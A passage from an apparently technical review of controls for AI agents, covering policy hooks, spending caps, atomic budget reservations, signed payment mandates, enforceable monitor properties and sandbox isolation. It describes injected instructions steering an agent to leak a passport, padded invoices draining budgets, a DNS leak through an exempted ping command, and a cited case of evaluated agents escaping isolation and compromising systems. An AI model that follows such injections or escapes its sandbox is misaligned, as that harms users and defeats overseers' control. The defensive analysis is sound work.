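None of the 16 hooks is specifically for model calls. A Guardian could check a token budget at the start of each turn, but one turn may involve several model calls. Sample code for AOS, a related standard from OWASP, lists a policy named "cost-control" for the tool-call hook, which suggests that the standard's designers considered spending.

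Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has the same initials but is a separate project. It defines eight points where a check can run, including one before and one after each model call, so a token budget fits more naturally. Its verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. The policy program keeps no memory between checks, so the host runtime has to supply all the session information it needs, including earlier tool calls and approvals. The policy program can refuse a call that exceeds the budget only if the host has added up the spending correctly. The host also carries out the verdict, so the company has to trust both the host and the policy program.

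Docker's *Hooks* page describes commands that can check, change, block or log an agent's tool calls. Products differ in what their hooks do by default. GitHub documents a hook in its Copilot software development kit that runs before every tool call and lets the call proceed if the developer's code returns nothing, so a rule that misses a case would fail open. Microsoft's design fails closed when a policy check produces an error.

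OpenClaw's *Building plugins* guide describes a partial counterpart to SecureClaw's exact approvals. When a plugin asks the user to approve a call, OpenClaw freezes the call's parameters, and plugins that run later can block the call but not alter it. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)* documentation assigns the standard AOS hooks to separate gateways for models, ordinary tools and MCP servers. By default, the gateways use one policy engine, much like the arrangement in which several entrances share a single decision point.

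Amazon's AgentCore Policy works at a tool gateway. Millstone and colleagues report that it treats each tool as an action that written rules can permit or forbid. They also describe Dogwood, which can evaluate earlier events and totals over a period of time, a capability needed to limit total purchases. They say the documented system does not selectively remove records or fields from a tool's results, so a company that needed this would have to add another filter.

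## How can a spending limit be made to hold?

A company can set a limit of €5 per task in its broker and still receive a bill for €50. This can happen if the limit only triggers a warning, or if several agents spend the same remaining money at the same moment.

### Warnings, hard caps and balances that refill

A spending alert sends a message when the bill reaches a set amount but doesn't stop the agent from spending more. A hard cap blocks further requests. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Spend limits* says that requests then return an error until someone raises the limit or the next month begins.

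A prepaid balance that refills automatically caps spending only if its owner also limits the number of refills. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had set his balance to recharge from his card in steps of $1,000. He later noticed what a weekend of coding had cost. Monthly caps also reset, so an agent with a €500 cap can spend €1,000 over two days, the last of one month and the first of the next.

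Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services that charge by usage should have a hard spending cap by default. Agents make it easy to start programs that call paid services, and a warning email sent at midnight does little good if the customer is asleep while the spending continues. Customers could still remove the cap by ticking a box to accept responsibility for later charges.

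The usual objection is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. Willison expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but cites no survey. An online shop that takes $20,000 an hour would lose more from an hour's closure than from that bill. But such a shop probably has staff who can remove the cap or set it far above normal spending. The default matters most to people who never open the settings, such as the Codex user who had set no limits.

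Customers also depend on the provider to keep offering a cap. In 2026, users in the OpenAI forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* reported that hard limits they had relied on were gone. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, says the limits returned on July 22. Baker works for Torii, which sells tools for managing software subscriptions and so benefits from doubts about providers' own controls.

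Baker also distinguishes limits on a single run from limits on a billing period. With only a €500 monthly cap, an agent stuck in a loop on the third of the month could spend the whole amount and then sit idle for four weeks. A limit on each run would stop the loop early, and the monthly cap would still limit total spending, so a company needs both.

### The limits AWS and Google Cloud introduced

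Two of the largest cloud providers added hard spending limits in 2026. Google announced its limits on July 28 (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*), and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its own on September 16.

| | Google Cloud spend cap | AWS spend limit |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One service in one project, each month | One project, each month |
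| At the limit | New requests to that service stop, and those in progress finish | AWS stops all the project's resources |
| Restart | At the start of the next month, or when someone lifts the cap | When the project's owner raises the limit |
| Stored data | Google keeps it | AWS deletes it after 90 days if nobody acts |
| Who can use it | Public preview, for four services | A limited number of customers |

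AWS intends its limit mainly for experiments and learning, though it allows production use where a brief pause is acceptable. The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher, so that ordinary variation doesn't shut the project down. Customers can also choose to have AWS block new resources about a week before the project is due to reach its limit, and pause the most expensive resources a few days later. Pausing reserved model capacity means deleting it, along with the weights of any model the customer has fine-tuned on it.

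Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a less drastic pause, but servers and storage that are already running continue to cost money, including any server an agent rented and never shut down. Once someone lifts the cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

A provider can enforce a cap only on spending it has already counted, and billing data arrives late. On Google Cloud, actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. To act sooner, Google usually enforces caps using estimates based on list prices, and Nambi reports that caps on AI services trigger within minutes. Customers still pay for anything they spend before the cap triggers, so Google Cloud suggests setting it slightly below the true maximum. OpenAI also warns that spending can slightly exceed its hard limits.

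The size of the overrun depends on how fast the agent spends. The loop in Mandiant's report cost more than $800 a minute, so a five-minute delay would have allowed over $4,000 in extra charges. Each provider's cap also covers only that provider's charges. These caps therefore work best as an outer limit, with tighter limits in the company's own broker, which can count a call before sending it.

### When two calls pass the same check

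The broker can still overspend if it checks the balance and updates it at different times. For example, if it has spent $70 of a $100 budget and two sub-agents each request a $20 call, it can approve both before recording either, which brings spending to $110.

| Moment | First call | Second call | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker finds $30 left and approves | | $70 |
| 2 | | Broker finds $30 left and approves | $70 |
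| 3 | Runs | Runs | $70 |
| 4 | Broker records $20 | | $90 |
| 5 | | Broker records $20 | $110 |

Each check was correct when the broker made it. The problem is the gap between checking and recording, which can last minutes if the broker waits for a slow model to finish.

An atomic reservation closes this gap. The broker checks the budget and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt.

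```
reserve(amount):                    # one request at a time
    if spent + held + amount > budget:
        refuse
    held = held + amount
```

The first call brings the total to $70 + $0 + $20 = $90, so the broker approves it and holds $20. The second call would bring the total to $70 + $20 + $20 = $110, so the broker refuses it. That sub-agent can try again once the first call has finished, in case it cost less than expected. If the company runs several copies of its broker, they all have to reserve from the same record, or the same race will occur between copies.

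Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a similar example with a budget of $100,000. One agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000, and each sees only its own accounts. Either purchase is affordable alone, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000. Database researchers call this write skew. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and a single "meta-agent" with the complete accounts accepts or refuses them using a fixed checklist rather than a language model.

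*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the race with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each model call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three calls passed the check in every one of 30 trials, for a total cost of 69 units per trial. With a lock and a reservation, none of 30 trials went over budget. The model's settings made the trials almost identical, so the results show how the race works, not how often it occurs in practice.

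The lock allowed only one of the three calls, although two would have cost just 46 units, which is under the limit of 60. The software had to reserve 31 units for each call because the actual cost wasn't known in advance, and two reservations would have totaled 62.

### Reserving the worst case and settling afterwards

Before sending a model call, the broker can count the input tokens. It cannot know how long the output will be, but it can set a maximum. Suppose a call has 40,000 input tokens at $3 per million and at most 8,000 output tokens at $15 per million. The most it can cost, in dollars, is

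$$40{,}000 \times \frac{3}{10^6} + 8{,}000 \times \frac{15}{10^6} = 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24.$$

1. The broker reserves $0.24 in one atomic step.
2. It sends the request with the output limit of 8,000 tokens.
3. The model writes 1,500 tokens, which cost $0.0225, so the call costs $0.1425 in total.
4. The broker records about $0.14 as spent and releases the remaining $0.10 or so.

This method, known as reserve and settle, keeps the total within budget but leaves some money idle while calls are running. With $1 left, the broker could run four such calls at once, although seven would fit at their actual cost. Lowering the maximum output to 2,000 tokens would reduce each reservation to $0.15 and let six calls run together, but any answer that needed more than 2,000 tokens would be cut off.

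The broker also needs a rule for calls that fail. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that limits what each agent may use, releases the reservation if it is certain that the call never started. If the connection breaks after the request is sent and there is no better measurement, the runtime records the full reserved amount. This protects the budget, but the company may count money it never spent.

Khan sets out the conditions under which reservations keep spending below the cap.

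- The broker's count of input tokens must be at least as high as the provider's.
- The provider must respect the output limit.
- Prices must stay the same during the session.
- The usage that the provider reports must not be lower than the usage it bills.

All four can fail. A provider may add its own text to the input, and if the runtime cancels an answer partway through, the final usage report may never arrive. Khan also warns that the output limit may not cover the hidden reasoning tokens that providers of reasoning models bill for, and recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit for them. The worst case has to include any charge for writing to the cache, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can ignore discounts for cached input, which only make the call cheaper than the reservation.

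In 160 runs with two models, Khan's reservation software never exceeded its cap and never wrongly refused a call. Khan also tested five existing methods with a cap of two cents, and all five overspent in all 30 runs. Three of them limit the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost. The other two add up the cost correctly but check it after each call, so they allow one call too many. A two-cent cap exaggerates this fault, since one extra call hardly matters in a budget of $100 unless many agents each make one at the same time.

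For a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates stayed within the cap as reliably as Khan's version. In Khan's version, code that copies a budget or spends it twice won't compile, which helps mainly when programmers forget the lock.

Cautious estimates can reserve far more money than calls cost. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin, reserved on average 6.2 times what a call cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count reduced the excess to 10% or less but added about one to two seconds to each call. In a trial with a five-cent cap, the default method served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents.

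### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

When a main agent delegates work, it can hand over part of its budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that work together, the sub-agent's allowance comes out of the main agent's. If the accounts-payable agent has €10 and gives its payment sub-agent €4, it keeps €6. Any agents that the sub-agent starts share its €4. Under this rule, the 826 child tasks in the Codex case could not together have spent more than their parent's budget.

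Software that enforces a spending limit must reject invalid inputs. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so a main agent with €10 could give a sub-agent minus €5 and end up with €15. The next version fixed this. If a parent agent has a limit on something, *Concordat* also does not allow the creation of a sub-agent without a limit on it.

Fixed shares can leave every agent with too little. Khan divided the 60-unit budget equally among the three sub-agents, giving each 20 units. Each call had to reserve 31 units, so none of them could make one. With a budget of 100, each had 33 units, and all three finished, having spent 69 units in total.

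A shared pool avoids this problem but can be unfair. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents drew on one pool of five cents. Together they spent four cents, but they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the money was available first come, first served. A runtime can combine the two methods by counting spending at several levels. *Agent libOS* charges each operation to the agent that performed it and to every agent above it. A company could then allow three sub-agents up to €4 each within a total of €10, so that no sub-agent could take everything and a busy one could use what the others left.

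A company can also divide part of its budget at the provider. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists an error for an API key that has reached its own monthly hard limit. If each department had its own key and limit, marketing's 10,000 reviews could not use up finance's budget.

### Tool fees that arrive after the call

Model providers publish their prices, but other tools may reveal a fee only after they are used. The search firm's charge per query is easy to reserve. Reserving enough for a credit-checking service that charges for each record it returns is harder, because the agent doesn't know how many records match. The broker can ask for at most 200 records and reserve the price of 200. If a service offers neither a quote nor a maximum, the company can only guess from past bills how much to reserve, and a cautious company might not let the agent use the service.

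If the broker has reserved €2 and the fee turns out to be €3, the broker has to record €3 and take the extra €1 from what is left of the budget, because it cannot undo the purchase. If the accounting fails after a call has taken effect, *Agent libOS* leaves the reservation open so that someone can resolve it later.

For a rented server, the broker can reserve the cost of a fixed period. If the server costs $2 an hour, the broker would reserve $48 for a day, and it should shut the server down when the day ends unless someone pays for another day.

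The company should also compare the broker's records with each invoice. If the provider has billed more than the broker recorded, a price may have changed, a usage report may have been incomplete, or someone may be using a stolen key.

### Signed mandates for purchases

When an agent buys from outside sellers, a signed spending mandate lets the sellers or their payment company also enforce the limit. A mandate is a statement of what the agent may buy, signed by a person with a private cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. For the printer paper, the clerk might authorize one order of four boxes from a named shop, placed before Friday and costing at most €60 in total. The payment company checks the signature and compares the order with these terms before taking any money. It would reject an order for 400 boxes, and the agent couldn't edit the mandate to allow 400 because the signature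 would no longer match.

SecureClaw's approval codes also tie an approval to one exact request, but only someone who holds the secret key can check them. Anyone with the clerk's public key can check a signature, so a seller can verify one without being able to forge it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates. One form covers a basket the buyer has already seen, and another covers a purchase the agent will choose later within stated limits.

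A signature proves what the clerk agreed to, but not how often the agent has used the mandate. An agent could present the same single-use mandate in two places at once, the same race as in the $100 example. To prevent this, whoever pays has to mark the mandate as used in one atomic step. The mandate's terms also matter, because a mandate for €500 of office supplies allows the agent to spend the full amount on staples.

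Khan describes a simpler arrangement, a payment gateway called ATXP that refuses requests once the agent's wallet is empty. The gateway limits total spending regardless of what the agent buys, but it cannot stop a request already in progress from exceeding the balance.

### Four limits on one session

A spending limit alone may take effect only after an attacker or a loop has used up most of the task's budget. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues add three limits that can detect trouble sooner. The host runtime checks all four limits before it sends a tool's result back to the model. The researchers tested them at three levels of strictness.

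| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size, in tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input size, in tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth from one call to the next, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool-calling turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit also triggers when growth is large compared with the first input, and a separate limit caps the number of tool calls in a single turn.

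Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at every level. The growth limit usually acted first, often at the second turn. But recorded attacks cannot adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built sequences that stayed below the growth limit, including the one that grew by 9,999 tokens at a time. Other limits stopped all of these. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105 despite the $0.10 limit, because the runtime checks the cost only after a call finishes. A reservation would have blocked that last call.

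In a live test, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and the model provider rejected the other two because the input was too large.

The growth limit rarely caused false alarms. At the moderate level, it interrupted two of 1,050 harmless runs, both of which began with an unusually short input. A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens caused no false alarms on the same runs and also stopped the six kinds of attack it was tried on. However, it let through an average of 26.1% of each attack before stopping it, compared with 5.1% for a growth limit adjusted to avoid the two false alarms.

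Long tasks were a much bigger problem. The moderate limit of five tool-calling turns in a row interrupted all 60 harmless tasks that needed eight to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then made this limit depend on how much the input was growing. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 tasks, although the $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven of them. The four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used those 60 tasks to design the new rule, so it might still interrupt other long tasks.

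Zhang and colleagues tried releasing money in stages so that long tasks could finish. The agent started with $0.10, and its limit rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. Ordinary software verified each milestone, so a progress report from the model or a tool could not release money. For the accounts-payable agent, a milestone might be the bank's confirmation that it has paid another ten invoices.

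The researchers ran 24 tasks under this schedule and under a fixed limit of $0.10, with the other three limits switched off. Agents completed 22 tasks with staged release and 13 with the fixed limit. The fixed limit cut off nine tasks, each with nine of its ten milestones complete.

The two budgets were unequal, so this doesn't show that milestones help. The agents with staged release could spend at least 30% more before they finished, and they spent more on average ($0.113 per task compared with $0.099). The order of the runs may have mattered too. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed limit went first, and agents under that limit had far more of their input cached, at a lower price, when they went second. Since the staged agents had at most $0.13 until they reached the last milestone, a fixed limit of $0.13 might have let just as many tasks finish. But an agent stuck in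 a loop could then have spent the full $0.13, while staged release would have held it at $0.10.

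## What can a gateway not guarantee, and what risks does it add?

A gateway can cap the accounts-payable agent's spending by refusing any call that would exceed the limit. But it can't ensure that the bank pays Alder's invoice by Friday, because refusing calls doesn't help if the bank's server is down. Computer scientists have worked out in general terms which rules a checking program can enforce, and the answer differs across the four properties.

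### Rules that a refusal can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses mechanisms that monitor each step of a running program and stop it just before it would break a rule. These include reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protections. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or what it would have done with different data.

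This limits the rules it can enforce. It must be possible to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others. Any violation must happen at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Rules of this kind are called safety properties, and they all have the form "nothing bad ever happens". Let $P$ be the set of runs that obey the rule, and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

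$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P.$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule has a point after which no continuation $\beta$ can save it.

"Spending never exceeds €100" fits this definition. If the agent has spent €90 and makes a €20 payment, that payment is the bad step, and spending has still exceeded €100 even if the payment is later refunded. "Pay only accounts listed in the contract database" fits for the same reason.

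Schneider concludes that forbidding more than necessary never breaks a safety property, so a broker can err on the side of caution. Schneider also concludes that several monitors in a row enforce all of their rules together, so a company can check payments in one gateway and spending in another without weakening either check.

### Promises about what will happen

A broker that refused every request would obey all such rules but pay no invoices. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) precisely defines the missing requirement, called liveness. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and every unfinished run can still go on to satisfy it. One of the paper's examples is guaranteed service, under which every request eventually gets an answer.

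Suppose Alder's invoice has been unpaid for a month. The bank might still pay it tomorrow, so a monitor can never determine that the rule has failed. Stopping the agent would only prevent the payment.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Pay each invoice once, to the account in the contract" combines the safety property "never pay twice or to another account" with the liveness property "eventually pay". A gateway can enforce the safety property, but whether the invoice is eventually paid depends on the agent, the model provider and the bank.

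A monitor cannot enforce a deadline such as "pay by 5 p.m. on Friday", even though the deadline has a definite moment of failure. Schneider classes a maximum waiting time, Gligor's version of availability, as a safety property, but Basin, Jugé and colleagues show in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* that a monitor cannot enforce it. They distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

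A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can count ticks and block any login that comes too early. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Three ticks without a delivery don't break that rule, but the fourth does, and the monitor can neither hold back the tick nor produce the delivery.

The gateway also can't make the bank respond in time, since it controls neither the clock nor the bank's server. But it can send a reply of its own, so as long as it is working, it can enforce the rule "Every request gets a result or an error within 30 seconds." An error lets the clerk pay the invoice by hand, but the agent still hasn't paid it.

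Hourly charges raise the same difficulty for cost control. A rented server adds to the bill as time passes, and the broker cannot refuse an hour. It can shut the server down, but that takes time too. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a design for holding agents to formal agreements, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) therefore set money aside for the shutdown. If $b$ is the bill so far, $r$ the hourly charge, $h$ the longest time a shutdown can take and $B$ the budget, the broker enforces

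$$b + rh \le B.$$

A gateway that checks the bill only every $p$ hours can leave a server running until the next check only if $b + r(p + h) \le B$, where $b$ is the current bill, $r$ is the server's hourly price, $h$ is the shutdown time in hours and $B$ is the budget. For a $2-an-hour server with a $100 budget, hourly checks and a 15-minute shutdown, the gateway must shut the server down at the first check that finds a bill above $97.50. The agent cannot spend the $2.50 reserve on anything else.

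### Secrets depend on runs that did not happen

Non-interference would stop Alder from inferring Birch's price from the agent's behaviour, but whether it holds depends on what Alder would have observed in another run with a different price. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement like this, on a whole set of runs, a hyperproperty (*Hyperproperties*, 2009). Another example is an average response time of under a second across all runs, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

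Blocking more is not always safer for requirements of this kind. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If someone removes the choices 0 and 1, the program always outputs the secret, although the original program could have done the same.

A gateway can leak information in a similar way. If it blocked the agent's weekly message to Alder only when Birch was cheaper, Alder could work out the comparison from the missing message. The boundary built by Millstone and colleagues returns the same kind of uninformative error for every denial and doesn't disclose which rule applied. They warn that counts, error messages, the order of results and response times can still reveal information.

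To protect a secret, a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check within one run. Schneider's example is "send nothing after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states. It allows everything until the first read, then refuses every message, including harmless ones. The labels in FIDES are a finer version of the same idea, but label creep can still cause them to block harmless messages.

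The table compares what the company wants with what a monitor can enforce.

| Property | What the company wants | Why a monitor cannot guarantee it | What a monitor can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Alder learns nothing about Birch's price | It depends on other possible runs | Alder receives nothing labelled as coming from Birch's contract |
| Integrity | The agent makes only the payments the clerk intends | The monitor has no access to the clerk's intention | Payments go only to accounts in the contract database |
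| Availability | The bank pays every invoice on time | The monitor controls neither time nor the bank | No department exceeds its quota, and late requests get an error |
| Cost control | No bill exceeds €100 | A provider may charge more than the monitor recorded | Recorded and reserved spending stays within €100 |

Cost control comes closest to a full guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues describe payments through instructions with a fixed limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The broker records each limit before it asks the provider to issue the card, so that for every card

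$$\text{amount charged} \le \text{limit on the card} \le \text{amount reserved}.$$

The provider is responsible for the first inequality and the broker for the second. If the provider lets charges exceed the limit by a few per cent, the broker must also reserve the excess.

### No other way out

Even an enforceable rule holds only if the gateway checks every call, a requirement known as complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes in detail what that requires. In the paper's design, the agent attaches to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract, whatever the tool returns. A gateway called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The agent has to find the proof, which is much harder than checking it.

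Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract sets a budget of €2,000, lets the agent send a passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and an injected message tells it to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock refuses both calls because no valid proof exists for either, so it does not have to detect the commission or the injection.

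The Airlock cannot make the agency finish the job, so it also holds the agency's €300 fee until the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass first, it refunds the family.

These guarantees hold even for a hostile agent, provided it is isolated. An isolated agent can affect things outside itself only through calls that the Airlock runs, not through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other programs. It also cannot alter a call's input after the call has started. A company could isolate an agent by running it in a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or keys, and no network route except perhaps to the model provider.

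Suppose the accounts-payable agent found the bank key and, while the broker was handling another call, made a €500 payment that put the agent over budget. The guarantee would then fail in one of three ways.

- The broker's ledger might not change. It would no longer match the bank account, and the broker would make later decisions from a false balance.
- The ledger might show the overspending. If the designers had not allowed for such a payment, their description of the tools was incomplete. If they had allowed for it, no call could pass, because the overspending might happen during any of them.
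- The ledger might record the payment correctly and still satisfy the contract. In that case the contract never expressed the intended budget.

Discovering the payment the next day does not restore a guarantee that was supposed to hold at every moment.

Isolation is sufficient for the proof but not necessary, since an agent can safely keep some direct access, such as to a public price list. Isolating the agent doesn't restrict other people, so a thief who steals the bank key from an employee's laptop can bypass the broker. Sandboxes can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

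If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives everything the agent reads, even when the Airlock checks every tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want the parties to decide whether the provider is an intended recipient. If it isn't, they can run the model on a machine they control or in a protected hardware environment.

The researchers formalised their theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time, or how much the search would cost.

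### Rules about actions that software can interpret

Even a gateway that handles every request may not be able to determine what a request means. Christodorescu and colleagues relate this to what security researchers call the semantic gap. For example, a rule about where an agent may click on a bank's page is so specific that it stops working when the bank redesigns the page. A rule like "do nothing harmful" is too vague for software to check.

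Operating systems reduce the gap by giving programs defined interfaces. Android, for example, can attach a permission to a protected service. An agent often turns a sentence into a tool call without such an interface. The ceLLMate system recovers much of the meaning by checking a browser's messages to websites instead of its clicks, but it relies on website developers to supply information about those messages.

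Shell commands are particularly hard to judge. In the Claude Code leak through DNS, a rule exempted ping, which people normally use to test a connection, based on the command's name, even though its argument could carry a secret. Narrow tools with separate fields, such as the payment tool, make an agent easier to control, but the agent then cannot handle a task that nobody anticipated.

The same problem can arise inside a gateway. The boundary by Millstone and colleagues can protect only the fields someone has described to it, and the released version handles complete requests and responses but not streamed results.

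### The wrong rule, correctly enforced

A family's travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues use this example to show the limits of their proofs, which can connect the clauses to a stated goal but not to what the family wanted.

Software could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that the contract allows but nobody would want. The family could then see the mismatched dates before signing. This is only a proposal so far, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists checking whether a policy matches people's intentions as an open research problem.

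Existing software catches narrower mistakes. The boundary by Millstone and colleagues uses Cedar, a language for writing permissions, and Cedar's analysis software can find rules that conflict, have no effect or deny everything. This analysis needs an accurate formal description of the tools, which the released version of the boundary doesn't provide. It also cannot check whether consistent rules are the ones the company needs.

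Some clauses require judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the parties appoint a particular model and prompt as an expert. The Airlock stores the expert's rating, so the agent cannot keep resubmitting the same evidence to get a better rating. But the contract then relies on a language model again, and a hotel could influence the rating with flattering photos.

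### One place that holds the keys

A broker keeps the bank key away from the agent, but it stores that key with the keys for the model provider and the search firm, so someone who breaks into the broker gets all of them. The attacker may also be able to read the company's prompts and tool results, which the broker has to read to apply its rules, and search the broker's logs for details of suppliers and payments.

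In March 2026, for example, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for requests to language models. They uploaded them to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code searched for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, databases and other servers, and sent them to an outside address.

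Users installed the malicious code themselves, so the attackers didn't need to break into each user's gateway. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, which LiteLLM used for security scanning. A compromised version of Trivy exposed a credential that let the attackers publish new releases of LiteLLM, which companies use partly for security.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. This may overstate the number of victims, because one company's automated systems can install the same package many times. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, while LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the latest version automatically.

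Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with its dependencies, were unaffected because the image uses fixed versions. Other users can get similar protection from a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of each package. PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions, but it can also delay an urgent security fix. PyPI therefore advises pairing the wait with a way to find and install those fixes sooner.

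A company can also reduce what a successful attacker gains. PyPI recommends short-lived publishing credentials because a thief can use a long-lived one well after stealing it, and the same reasoning applies to a broker's keys. If the company used separate brokers for the bank and the model provider, a break-in at one would not expose the key held by the other, but the company would have to coordinate identities, budgets and logs between the two brokers.

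### When the gateway is down

A required gateway also adds its own outages to those of the model and tools. If it works 99.9% of the time, the accounts-payable agent's expected downtime rises from 5 hours 45 minutes a month to about 6 hours 28 minutes. With two such gateways, either of which could do the job, both would be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month if they failed independently. Their failures would not be independent if both gateways received the same faulty update or relied on the same database.

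Copies of a broker need to share a ledger because they spend from one budget. If two copies lose contact with the ledger and keep approving payments, they may exceed the budget. If they refuse payments, the agent stops. The company can avoid this choice by dividing the budget in advance, for example by letting each copy approve up to €50 of a €100 budget alone. Together they can't exceed €100, but one copy may refuse a payment while the other still has money left.

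The company also has to decide what happens when the checker stops working. A system that fails open lets requests through unchecked. This keeps the agent available, but anyone who can overload the checker can bypass it. A system that fails closed refuses requests, so the same attacker can stop the company from paying its invoices.

The better choice depends on the action. Payments should fail closed, because a delay may incur a late fee but the company may never recover money sent to a thief. Looking up a supplier's public phone number could fail open, as long as the request contains nothing private and the search fee comes from a small prepaid balance. Millstone and colleagues make their boundary fail closed if it cannot identify the agent, load the rules or evaluate them. It also refuses a call that is waiting for approval if no decision arrives in time.

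A credential broker normally fails closed without any special setting, because the agent has no key of its own. Some of its protection can continue after it stops running. In the payment design by Ciliberto and colleagues, for example, cards already issued keep their limits when the Airlock stops. Total spending stays within the budget as long as the provider enforces those limits and nobody can issue new cards.

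### Where one protection weakens another

A spending cap can let an attacker stop the agent by using up its budget. Suppose the agent processes 50 invoices a night at about €0.20 each in model fees, with a nightly cap of €20. One invoice email padded with extra text could use up most of the €20 and leave other invoices unpaid. If each invoice also has its own €1 limit, the padded one costs at most €1 and the night's bill is at most about €10.80.

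An attacker could still send many padded invoices. The budget covers the 50 genuine invoices, which take €10, and ten padded ones at €1 each. Any more padded invoices could leave too little money to process all the genuine ones. A separate allowance for unknown senders would prevent that. The €1 limit will occasionally stop an unusually long genuine invoice, which the clerk will have to process.

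Caches create a conflict between cost and confidentiality. A provider or gateway that has already processed a piece of text can respond faster when the same text arrives again. If customers or departments share the cache, someone could infer from the response time whether another user had recently sent that text. Millstone and colleagues exclude timing and cache leaks from their protection, so a gateway that blocks every forbidden field may still have this weakness.

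Keeping a separate cache for each session removes the shared signal and may cost little. In the earlier 50-call example, all the savings from caching came from text repeated within the session. A shared cache could have made the first call cheaper too, but that call has only 2,000 input tokens, so this would save only about another half a cent. Sharing matters more when sessions are short and their standing instructions are long.

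Retries make the agent more reliable, but several parts of the system may retry the same call without coordinating. If the runtime, the gateway and the provider's client software each try up to three times, one request can become $3^3 = 27$ attempts. The last call in the 50-call session has 51,000 input tokens, which cost about 15 cents without caching. If all 27 attempts timed out and the provider still billed for them, they would cost $4.13, more than the whole session should have cost. The company can prevent this by letting only one part retry and charging all the attempts to a single reservation.

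Extra checks also take time, though usually not much. SecureClaw's policy checks would add about 1.5 seconds to a task with 100 calls, but asking a provider for exact token counts, as Khan did, would add 100 to 200 seconds.

Lost work is often the larger drawback. Task completion fell with Muruaga's checks, SecureClaw and the boundary by Millstone and colleagues. But many of the requests that agents fulfilled without the boundary involved a leak or a forbidden change. When Millstone and colleagues counted only permitted tasks that agents completed safely, and weighted each group of related tasks equally, the boundary raised the completion rate by 21.8 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 35.2 points.

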